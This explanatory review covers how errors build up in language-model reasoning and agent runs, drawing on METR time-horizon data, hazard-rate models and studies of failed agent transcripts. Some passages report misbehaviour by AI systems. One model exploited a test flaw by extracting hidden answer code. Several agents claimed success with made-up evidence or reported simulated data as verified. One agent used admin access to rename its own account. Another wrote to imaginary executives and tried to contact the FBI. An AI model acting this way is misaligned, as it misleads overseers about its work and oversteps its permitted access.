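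Many other processes produce power laws. Suppose errors follow simple two-state chains, but the recovery rate r differs between tasks and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a given task, a burst lasts longer than n steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Averaged over all tasks, with one burst from each, this probability is 1/(n + 1), which approaches a power law for long bursts. The power law arises because errors are harder to recover from in some tasks than in others, even though no task is near a critical point.

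In the customer-service data, a lognormal distribution and a power law with an upper cutoff both fitted better than a pure power law. The largest avalanches grew with task length, from 7 to 490 in the puzzle. But a burst of errors cannot last longer than the run that contains it, so longer runs would allow larger avalanches in almost any model.

The case for "weak chaos", a term that usually describes systems in which nearby paths separate more slowly than exponentially, is based on how errors spread when steps depend on one another. When each step depended on only one earlier layer of steps, an exponential curve fitted the growing gap between paths better. At depths of two or more, a power law fitted better in 67% to 70% of the comparisons. However, the gap stopped growing after about 7 to 12 steps. Exponential growth also slows as it approaches a ceiling, so over such a short range it can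 look like a power law. The two curves also fitted almost equally well at these depths. The largest average difference in AIC, a score for comparing statistical models, was about 0.65, which favors the power law by a factor of only 1.4.

Song and Cai reject the idea of a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Their data support a more modest description, in which errors cluster, persist and stay within limits set by the task. This rules out the pⁿ formula's assumption that errors are independent. They do not name the language models they tested, so it is unclear which systems this description covers.

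### Two theories of unstable reasoning

Two papers from 2026 derive a maximum useful length for a chain of reasoning. They start from nearly opposite assumptions.

*Limited Reasoning Space* assumes that errors grow. It treats the state of the reasoning as a vector and approximates the effect of each step as linear. If each step multiplies an error by exp(λ) and adds random noise with variance σ², the variance of the accumulated error follows

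v(n+1) = exp(2λ) v(n) + σ².

Starting from zero, it reaches a tolerance Ψ after

N = (1/(2λ)) ln(1 + Ψ (exp(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. With λ = 0.1, σ² = 0.01 and Ψ = 1, this is about 16 steps. With λ = −0.1, the variance would level off well below the tolerance, so the limit depends on the assumed growth. The paper describes growth as typical of complex tasks, in which a model expands on its ideas, but it does not show this by comparing nearby runs.

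The paper instead estimates λ from the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model chooses the next one. The entropy of attention is high when the weight is spread over many tokens. People marked the first wrong step in 100 solutions to mathematics problems, and a statistical fit then separated the steps before this point from the rest. The paper defines λ as 0.85 times the entropy minus 2.5, so λ is positive when the entropy exceeds the fitted boundary of about 2.94. A positive λ therefore means that a step resembles those after a known mistake, but it does not show that a small difference would grow. Entropy may also rise because there is more text to attend to, since its maximum over n tokens is ln n.

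The paper also reports that accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, drops sharply once solutions exceed about 20 steps. Harder problems need longer solutions, so the drop does not show that length is the cause. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, one table reports a score of 12.5% for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and another reports 76.8% for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The change of version is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

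Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, assumes that differences shrink. Suppose the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true or false, and let ρ measure how much its current state reveals about the right answer, from 0 for nothing to 1 for certainty. If each step multiplies this advantage by at most η, where η is below 1, then

ρ(n) ≤ ρ(0) ηⁿ.

With η = 0.95, an advantage of 0.9 falls to 0.1 in about 43 steps. Contraction makes old errors fade, which is good elsewhere in the study of error growth, but here it is harmful because the state also loses the information that separates right from wrong.

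The mathematics follows from the assumption, which Liao states explicitly but does not derive for language models. The assumption does not fit a model whose context still contains the whole question, because adding text does not remove the information that distinguishes one question from another, although the model may use that information badly. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that repeatedly replaces its context with a summary, because each summary can permanently lose information.

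Liao's experiments do not measure the predicted decay in a language model. One simulates a random walk along a line, without a language model. Another uses Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o to choose moves in TextWorld, a text-based game, and counts how many rooms the agent explores. The agent often went back and forth between a few rooms unless the program periodically reset its route and blocked repeated moves. But the program stored and reused the model's choice for each combination of room and available moves, so the agent had to make the same move whenever it returned to a room with the same options. This can trap the agent in a loop without any loss of information.

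Both assumptions could be true of the same system. In Lorenz's weather equations, two nearby paths separate, but two clouds of starting states eventually spread over the same attractor, and an observer who sees one state imprecisely can no longer tell which cloud it came from. The papers are about different distances, one between individual paths and the other between clouds of states, so evidence for one assumption is not evidence for or against the other.

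Cai, Wang and colleagues' survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a linear error equation much like the one in *Limited Reasoning Space*. But they warn that a reasoning state is not in general a differentiable vector, and they call the equation "an analytical scaffold rather than an empirical claim". They add that even where the equation applies, a growth factor above 1 means only that some errors can grow.

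### Stable loops and bounded drift

Language-model outputs sometimes settle into a repeating pattern when they are fed back in as inputs. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), several open and commercial models paraphrased human-written texts, then paraphrased the results, for 15 rounds. Although a paragraph can be reworded in many ways, the models soon returned to a few versions, often alternating between two. This alternation is an attractor cycle with a period of two, meaning that the state repeats every two updates. Switching prompts or models partway through disrupted the cycles only slightly.

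*Drift No More?* (2025) finds a similar limit in conversations. It measured how far models drifted from their intended behavior in rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Drift rose to a certain level and then fluctuated around it. The paper describes this as a balance between new noise and a pull back towards a stable level, much like the ceiling ε/(1 − L) in the basic recurrence.

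The drift may instead have reached its maximum, but that seems less likely because reminders of the goal lowered it. The reminders also changed the loop, so the experiment does not show how strong the pull was without them.

A stable state can still be wrong, like the counter that stayed exactly 10 too high in Serval's experiment. Stability means only that the loop resists small changes, which can include corrections.

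### Errors in a few decisive tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens. They expect the error rate of all other tokens to approach zero as context accumulates, because earlier text increasingly determines what can follow. If they are right, success may fall much more slowly with length than the pⁿ formula predicts.

How much this helps depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows. The table extends the earlier example, with 90 key tokens in 1,000 and a 1% risk of error in each, to longer texts. It gives the chance that the whole text is right:

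| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The running-sum task belongs in the first row because every turn requires a new lookup and a new total. A long report may have far fewer decisive choices, such as which data to use, and much of the text follows from them. Agents probably fall in between. Many lines of code follow from the sales agent's choice of date format, but a larger project also requires new choices that earlier ones don't settle.

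The experiments with planted errors are evidence against the hypothesis that later tokens keep getting less likely to be wrong as context grows. For models that condition on their own mistakes, extra context helps only if it is mostly correct. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, accuracy fell with length even when the share of correct items in the context was held fixed. That study measured accuracy per answer item rather than per token, so it does not directly refute the hypothesis.

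One could look for decisive tokens by changing one choice at a time, letting the model continue, and counting how often the final result changes. Like the test for chaos, this needs a control in which no choice is changed. Repeating the test on tasks of different lengths would show which row of the table fits. With an agent, one would also have to restore the files and databases after each attempt.

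## What success rates on longer benchmark tasks show

In the running-sum experiments, every step is equally easy, but most real tasks get harder as they get longer. The best-known data on such tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Several researchers have used this data to study whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The question is hard to answer because the data record whether each run succeeded but not where it went wrong.

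### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time skilled professionals need to complete it. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow attempt affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

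For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With h = 2 hours and b = 0.8, an agent would succeed at 86% of 12-minute tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, not in the number of steps the agent takes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as repeated one-hour tasks, and adding up 10,000 numbers isn't a long task because many people could each add a part.

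### The newest figures

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

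Results are weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. This seems to conflict with the staff's assessment, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the two statements refer to different models.

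We would expect this gap if recovery depends on checks. A coding agent can run tests and repair what fails, but it has no comparable way to find out that a research idea is dull. However, the gap isn't good evidence for this explanation, because differences in training could also produce it. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so models have had more useful practice at those tasks.

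In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (METR, 2026). The new tasks alone changed some models' horizons a lot, raising GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Estimates became less certain as models approached the end of this range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

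Cheating adds another uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Even if such a run is counted as a success, it is not evidence of whether the agent can get through a long task without lasting errors.

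The growth trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

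### Constant and falling hazards

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 to read METR's curves as survival curves, like those that describe how long patients or light bulbs last. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. In Ord's original model the hazard is constant, so

p(t) = ½^(t/h).

The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. The formula is again pⁿ, with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps.

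In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter:

p(t) = ½^((t/h)ᵏ).

The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard 100 minutes into a task is 40% of the hazard at 10 minutes. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people.

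This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. Ord describes the models' values as clustered around 0.6. Hamilton's own range for the best models is 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.6 is its lower end, and the choice makes a difference:

| Curve | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is two hours |
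|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 93% | 6% | 104 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 92% | 9% | 65 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 6 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% | 0.08 seconds |
| METR's curve, b = 0.8 | 86% | 25% | 23 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than that horizon and less on shorter ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long while its 80% horizon was only average. The fitted k was ordinary, which puzzled Ord, who was inclined to attribute this to noise in the data.

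### A falling hazard without recovery

The fitted hazard falls over the course of a task. Hamilton inferred from this that models get better at surviving as they go rather than accumulating errors, since mistakes that piled up until they spoiled the result should make the hazard rise. But the fitted hazard is an average over many different tasks, so it can fall even if no single task gets safer.

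Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per unit of length, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2. No agent ever repairs anything. At length 1, the success rate is

(exp(−0.1) + exp(−2))/2 = 52%.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per unit of length, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2. The success rate is then 52% at length 1 and (exp(−0.4) + exp(−8))/2, or 34%, at length 4. A constant hazard fitted to the first rate would predict 0.52 to the fourth power, or 7%, at length 4. The average hazard among the surviving runs falls from 1.05 at the start to 0.35 at length 1 and 0.10 at length 4, because by then nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed. A Weibull curve through the two success rates has k = 0.37. Hamilton's figure for people is the same, so it does not show that people correct their errors better than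 models do. It could also arise if some people know the relevant field and others don't.

Demographers know this effect well. If some people are frailer than others, the death rate among the survivors can fall even though nobody's own risk does. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao notes that Ord mentioned the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that a mix of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the curve's b is at most 1. This condition holds whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and both numbers are published.

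The average hazard can even fall while the hazard within every task rises. Suppose the hazard at time t is 0.05t in the easy tasks and 4t in the hard ones, so an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. Success is then 56% at length 1 and 34% at length 4, whereas a constant hazard that also gave 56% at length 1 would give 10% at length 4. The fitted k is 0.45, although k is 2 within each task. Zhao shows that no curve of METR's type or of the Weibull type, however precisely measured, can rule out a rising hazard within tasks.

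A hazard that never falls also doesn't rule out recovery. In Wang and colleagues' example, runs become contaminated and can then fail permanently. If agents never recover, the hazard of permanent failure rises from zero to about 3% per step. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, the hazard is much lower but still never falls, rising from zero to about 0.5%.

Measuring task length in human time causes a further problem. Suppose a task that takes a person four times as long needs only 2.3 times as many agent steps, perhaps because the agent writes in one go what a person would write in many small pieces. If the number of steps always grows as human time to the power 0.6, a fixed risk per step produces a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The hazard per unit of human time then falls as the task goes on, even though the risk per step is constant and the agent neither learns nor recovers during the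 task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is in fact an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each student. In their main model, the chance of success depends on

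α − βθ,

where α is the ability of the AI and θ the difficulty of the task. The difficulty is a smooth function of human time plus two random deviations, one shared by related tasks and one for the task itself. METR's curve assumes that the function is a straight line in the logarithm of human time. The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and it predicts held-out results better.

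Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch may exist because many 20-minute tasks take people a long time for reasons that matter little to an AI, such as having to look things up. That is more plausible than reading the stretch as part of a survival curve, which would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second and thirtieth minute of a task. Any single k fitted to all lengths also has to average over this stretch.

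### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ widely in how often an agent solves them. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only 1.6% of tasks and all fail on another 1.6%. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all runs of a task by the same AI agree in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

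So even tasks of about the same human length differ in difficulty. These differences account for much of the failure rate and are large enough to make an average hazard fall. The agent always succeeded on a third of the tasks, but it may have made several mistakes in each run and repaired them all. The tasks it always failed don't necessarily contain an impossible step, since errors could have accumulated beyond repair every time.

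Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant, running a two-hour task twice exposes the agent to as much total hazard as running a four-hour task of the same kind once. The chance of two successes at two hours should therefore equal the chance of one success at four hours, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as it is the same at both lengths. In the example with hazards of 0.1 and 2, the chance of two successes at length 1 and the chance of one success at length 2 are both 42%.

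If the hazard changes, the factor of 2 becomes

2^(1/k).

If k = 2, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.4 times as long. If k = 0.5, the longer task would have to be four times as long. Comparing the curves for single and double successes therefore gives an estimate of k within tasks.

For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates of the factor lie between about 1.2 and 1.35, and all five 95% intervals are entirely below 2. These estimates use runs that METR launched at different times, because runs launched together may fail together for reasons such as a faulty server, and such failures would look like a rising hazard. In the newer and larger data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When the analysis includes only tasks on which people were timed, none of the ten leading models has an interval entirely below 2.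 If the hazard clearly fell, the interval should lie entirely above 2, but it does not for any model in any of the main analyses.

This leaves the claim of a falling hazard unsupported and gives some support to the claim of a rising one. That support holds only if long tasks have the same mix of difficulties as short ones, and if the first two hours of a four-hour task are as risky as a two-hour task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so nobody can use them to check these assumptions. Zhao also points out that k would exceed 1 if the difficulty of tasks for an AI grew faster than the time they take humans, even if errors did not build up.

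### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent's average success rate can mislead when people rely on it to succeed repeatedly. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* compares pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, with pass^k, the share it solves in all k attempts. The gap was substantial for every model tested on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, and on an airline customer-service version of τ-bench.

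The gap between the share of tasks an agent solves at least once and the share it solves every time depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, then over five attempts it solves 97% of tasks at least once and 3% every time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both figures are 50%. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon fall between these cases, and it solved about two thirds at least once and one third every time. Retrying can help only with the third it solved on some attempts but not others. On the tasks it never solved, more attempts of the same kind would probably fail too.

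Because failures cluster in certain tasks, requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly shortens its horizon less than a constant hazard would imply. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which finds that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

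Princeton University evaluated models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured environments and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton attributes to the larger number of solution paths open to a large model. Consistency does not imply success, since an agent that fails a task every time is also consistent. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order, which fits the earlier observation that runs can diverge early and still reach the same result.

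Agents also coped well with technical faults such as a failing tool, but some were sensitive to rewording of their instructions. A plausible reason is that a misread instruction, unlike a failing tool, produces no error message.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

Much useful work needs a success rate far above 50%. The fitted curves nearly agree around the middle, where most of the data lie, but they differ greatly at high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve gives, and the data do not clearly favor either. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering the data. At least some of these formulas also break down at short lengths, since the table above includes a value of 0.08 seconds and no person finishes any task in that time.

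METR does not report a 99% horizon for practical reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. An agent would need to solve 299 independent tasks of similar length without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Repeating the same tasks adds little information because the results agree so often between runs. Scoring errors also matter. If the scoring software is wrong on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. If so, the 99% horizon would grow at a similar rate, but its length would still be unknown.

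The same 99% success rate can also affect users in different ways. If each run has a 1% risk of failure, a shop that orders the same report every month will receive a wrong one about once every eight years. If one kind of task in a hundred always fails, most shops will never see an error, and the rest will see one every month. Users can discover the second kind of failure more easily with a trial run.

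### Data that could separate recovery from difficulty

Testing whether agents recover from errors requires holding the task fixed and examining the steps within each run. Zhao proposes using the same task at several lengths, each continuing the one before, with repeated runs and planted errors. For the sales agent, the shortest version could end with the cleaned table, the next with the monthly totals and the longest with the finished reports. A different mix of tasks then couldn't explain a change in the failure rate between versions.

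The later failures could still come from harder steps, since the monthly reports may be more difficult than the table. To test this, one could start some runs at the later stage from a correct saved state and compare them with runs that reached that stage on their own. If both groups fail equally often from there on, the later steps are hard in themselves. If the runs that did the earlier work fail more often, their history is lowering their success rate, either through faulty files or through self-conditioning.

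A researcher could measure recovery directly by planting an error. Starting from the same saved state, the researcher would run the agent many times with the right date format and many times with the wrong one. They would record whether the agent notices the error, how many steps it needs to correct it, and whether it also repairs the files it made in the meantime. Planting the error both early and late in the run would show whether the recovery rate changes as the work goes on.

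For ordinary runs, a verifier would have to judge the state after every step or every few steps, instead of only the final result. Researchers could then count how often a good state turns bad and how often a bad one turns good, to estimate the error rate q and the recovery rate r of the two-state chain. They would need enough runs to estimate both rates separately for each task. If they pooled the tasks first, the late steps would again come mostly from the tasks with the longest runs, and a falling error rate could reflect which tasks remain rather than a change in the agent.

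## What records of failed agent runs show

Transcripts of finished runs can show where an error began and whether the agent repaired it. Reading them is slow, so many analyses only label the final failure, for example as "incorrect verification". A few recent studies trace the failure back to the step where it began.

### Ninety-five failures, from first fault to wrong answer

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches, files and calculations. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. It then recorded how the fault spread, whether anything in the transcript contradicted it and how the agents responded.

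In 42% of the runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up. For example, one passed an invented file path, "path_to_local_copy", to a tool, which then reported success. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. Both figures partly result from how the fault and symptom are defined. The symptom is the final wrong answer or the end of the run, so an early fault almost always has a long gap after it. Recording only the earliest fault also lowers the first figure. If a run contains three faults at random points, the median position of the first is 21% of the way through. But this effect can't fully explain why the recorded faults are so early, because the annotator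 found a second, independent fault in only 34 runs.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent had the evidence and no agent acted on it. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for instance, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

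An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop. In the earlier formula, where each periodic correction multiplies the error by r, such a response has an r close to 1.

According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs. These are estimates, since nobody reran the agents with these changes.

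### The agent that waited 81 turns

Wang and colleagues also describe a run, separate from the 95, in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, with Alex's name in the greeting, and waited.

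For the remaining 81 turns the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Two of the agent's observations had contained evidence of the problem.

During this time, the agent changed only two things outside its own state: it renamed the account and sent a misdirected message. Its false belief that it had asked Alex did not become more wrong from the first turn to the last, but each additional turn was wasted. Restoring the agent's own state would have removed the belief but left the account renamed.

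No agent in the 95 runs did lasting damage to a shared system, because the runs are mostly question-answering and programming tasks in closed environments. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cause such damage.

### What a collection of failures cannot show

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, as the annotator, with a separate instance for each run. They have no figures for how well its labels agree with people's, but they compared its results on the Who&When runs with existing human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The annotator's step was within one step of the human-labeled step in 59% of runs. It was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs, often because the plan contained a wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

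It was later in 11 runs. In most of these, the agents had repaired the error people had marked, but a different fault caused the failure.

The transcripts come from collections published in 2025, so they record older systems. Some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' reasoning. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. The agents had no further chance to fix any earlier mistakes.

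The biggest limitation is that every run studied had failed. Suppose agents make one serious error in each of 1,000 runs and repair it in 700. A collection of the 300 failures would contain no successful repairs, even though agents repaired 70% of their errors. Because the method selects a fault whose consequences lasted to the end of the run, it was almost guaranteed to find that no response removed the error. Estimating how often agents recover also requires successful runs.

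### Coding agents that failed and succeeded

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs (1,184 failed and 610 successful) on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs paired seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three kinds of surrounding software. A language model drafted the labels, and people checked them and made the final decisions.

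Three points were marked in each failed run: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which no correct recovery followed (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run length was 27 steps. Unlike the distance to the end of a run, the delay between the decisive error and the first visible sign measures how long an error stays hidden. The time left for recovery was less than one step in 39% of failed runs and more than ten steps in 239 runs.

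In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no return at step 6, but they define it by what the agent went on to do, and copying the finished pages into the repository at step 23 might still have saved the run.

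Errors were common in successful runs too, and 71% of them recovered from at least one. Since every failed run contains a decisive error, about 1,617 runs contained an error and about 433 of those (27%) still succeeded. The recovery rate per error could be considerably higher, because a failed run may contain several repaired errors and needs only one that isn't repaired. (The 55% recovery rate for desktop tasks in *When to Intervene?* counts errors, not runs.)

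Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Given the number of successful and failed runs in the study, this implies a success rate of about 57% when agents responded and about 6% when they didn't.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of responding. In a failed run, only responses before the point of no return count, and half the failed runs had reached that point by step 12, while successful runs have no such cutoff. Some tasks may also produce clearer signals and make errors easier to repair. A fairer test would be to plant errors and require only some agents to deal with the signal before continuing.

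The labels also suggest that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. In 58% of failed runs, the information needed to avoid the decisive error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. Unchecked assumptions were the largest group, at 31%. One agent saw a message that the program "sudo" was not found, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created the folder somewhere else.

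Such errors are also hard to notice from outside. Zhao and colleagues gave another language model the beginnings of runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, the model detected 18% of the runs that had. Adding the core requirements raised this to 29%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, detection rose from 3% to 22%, since nothing in a transcript looks wrong to a reader who doesn't know what the agent should have done. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but they rarely came before the point of no return.

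After the point of no return, 82% of failed runs continued for some time. In 24% of failed runs, the agent tried to repair the wrong cause, and these runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some stage claimed success with made-up evidence, usually at or after the point of no return. The length of a failed run is a poor measure of how far an error spread, because many of its steps may be futile repairs.

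### Making the same kind of task longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, come closer to comparing one task at several lengths, as proposed earlier. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's retries don't add to it. They lengthen tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success fell sharply beyond a length that differed between settings.

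On the robot tasks, the success rate of the GPT-5 agent fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at longer ones. If each level added one more subtask as hard as the first, and failures were independent, the rates would be 86%, 79% and 74%. The observed fall is much steeper, but it can't come from errors that feed back into the agent's later decisions, because the agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out. In one plan, the robot tries to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. Longer tasks were harder to plan, and the agent had no chance to notice and correct mistakes.

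One of HORIZON's seven failure categories is "history error accumulation", in which later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct. In a database example, an early table still contains deleted records, and every later analysis built on it overstates the totals. This matches the sales agent's date error. But the category also covers an agent that repeats a failed click many times, which does not make the original mistake larger. In one recorded case, an agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. Even after reading the correct total of $365.42, it kept leaving the order page for the video games section until it reached the 60-step limit.

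Errors of this kind belong to a group that also includes problems in the environment, misunderstood instructions and bad plans. The whole group accounts for 72.5% of failures, so that figure does not measure how often errors accumulate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* finds that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. A language model assigned the categories, after a check on 40 failed runs. Its agreement with one human annotator was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators reached only 0.61 with each other, so the categories are evidently hard to tell apart, even for experts.

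### A year with a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested much longer runs of simple decisions in *Vending-Bench*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering goods by email, restocking, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. Every model they tested went off course in some runs and rarely recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

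In its shortest run, the same model mistakenly assumed that an order had already arrived, so its attempts to restock failed. It also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Waiting for the delivery and checking the stock again would have corrected the first mistake.

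Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context filled up, and they conclude that memory limits were not the cause. That conclusion is a little too strong. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of a run, so most of a long run took place with a full context. The result makes it unlikely that filling the context triggers a breakdown, but an agent could still break down much later because it had lost something important.

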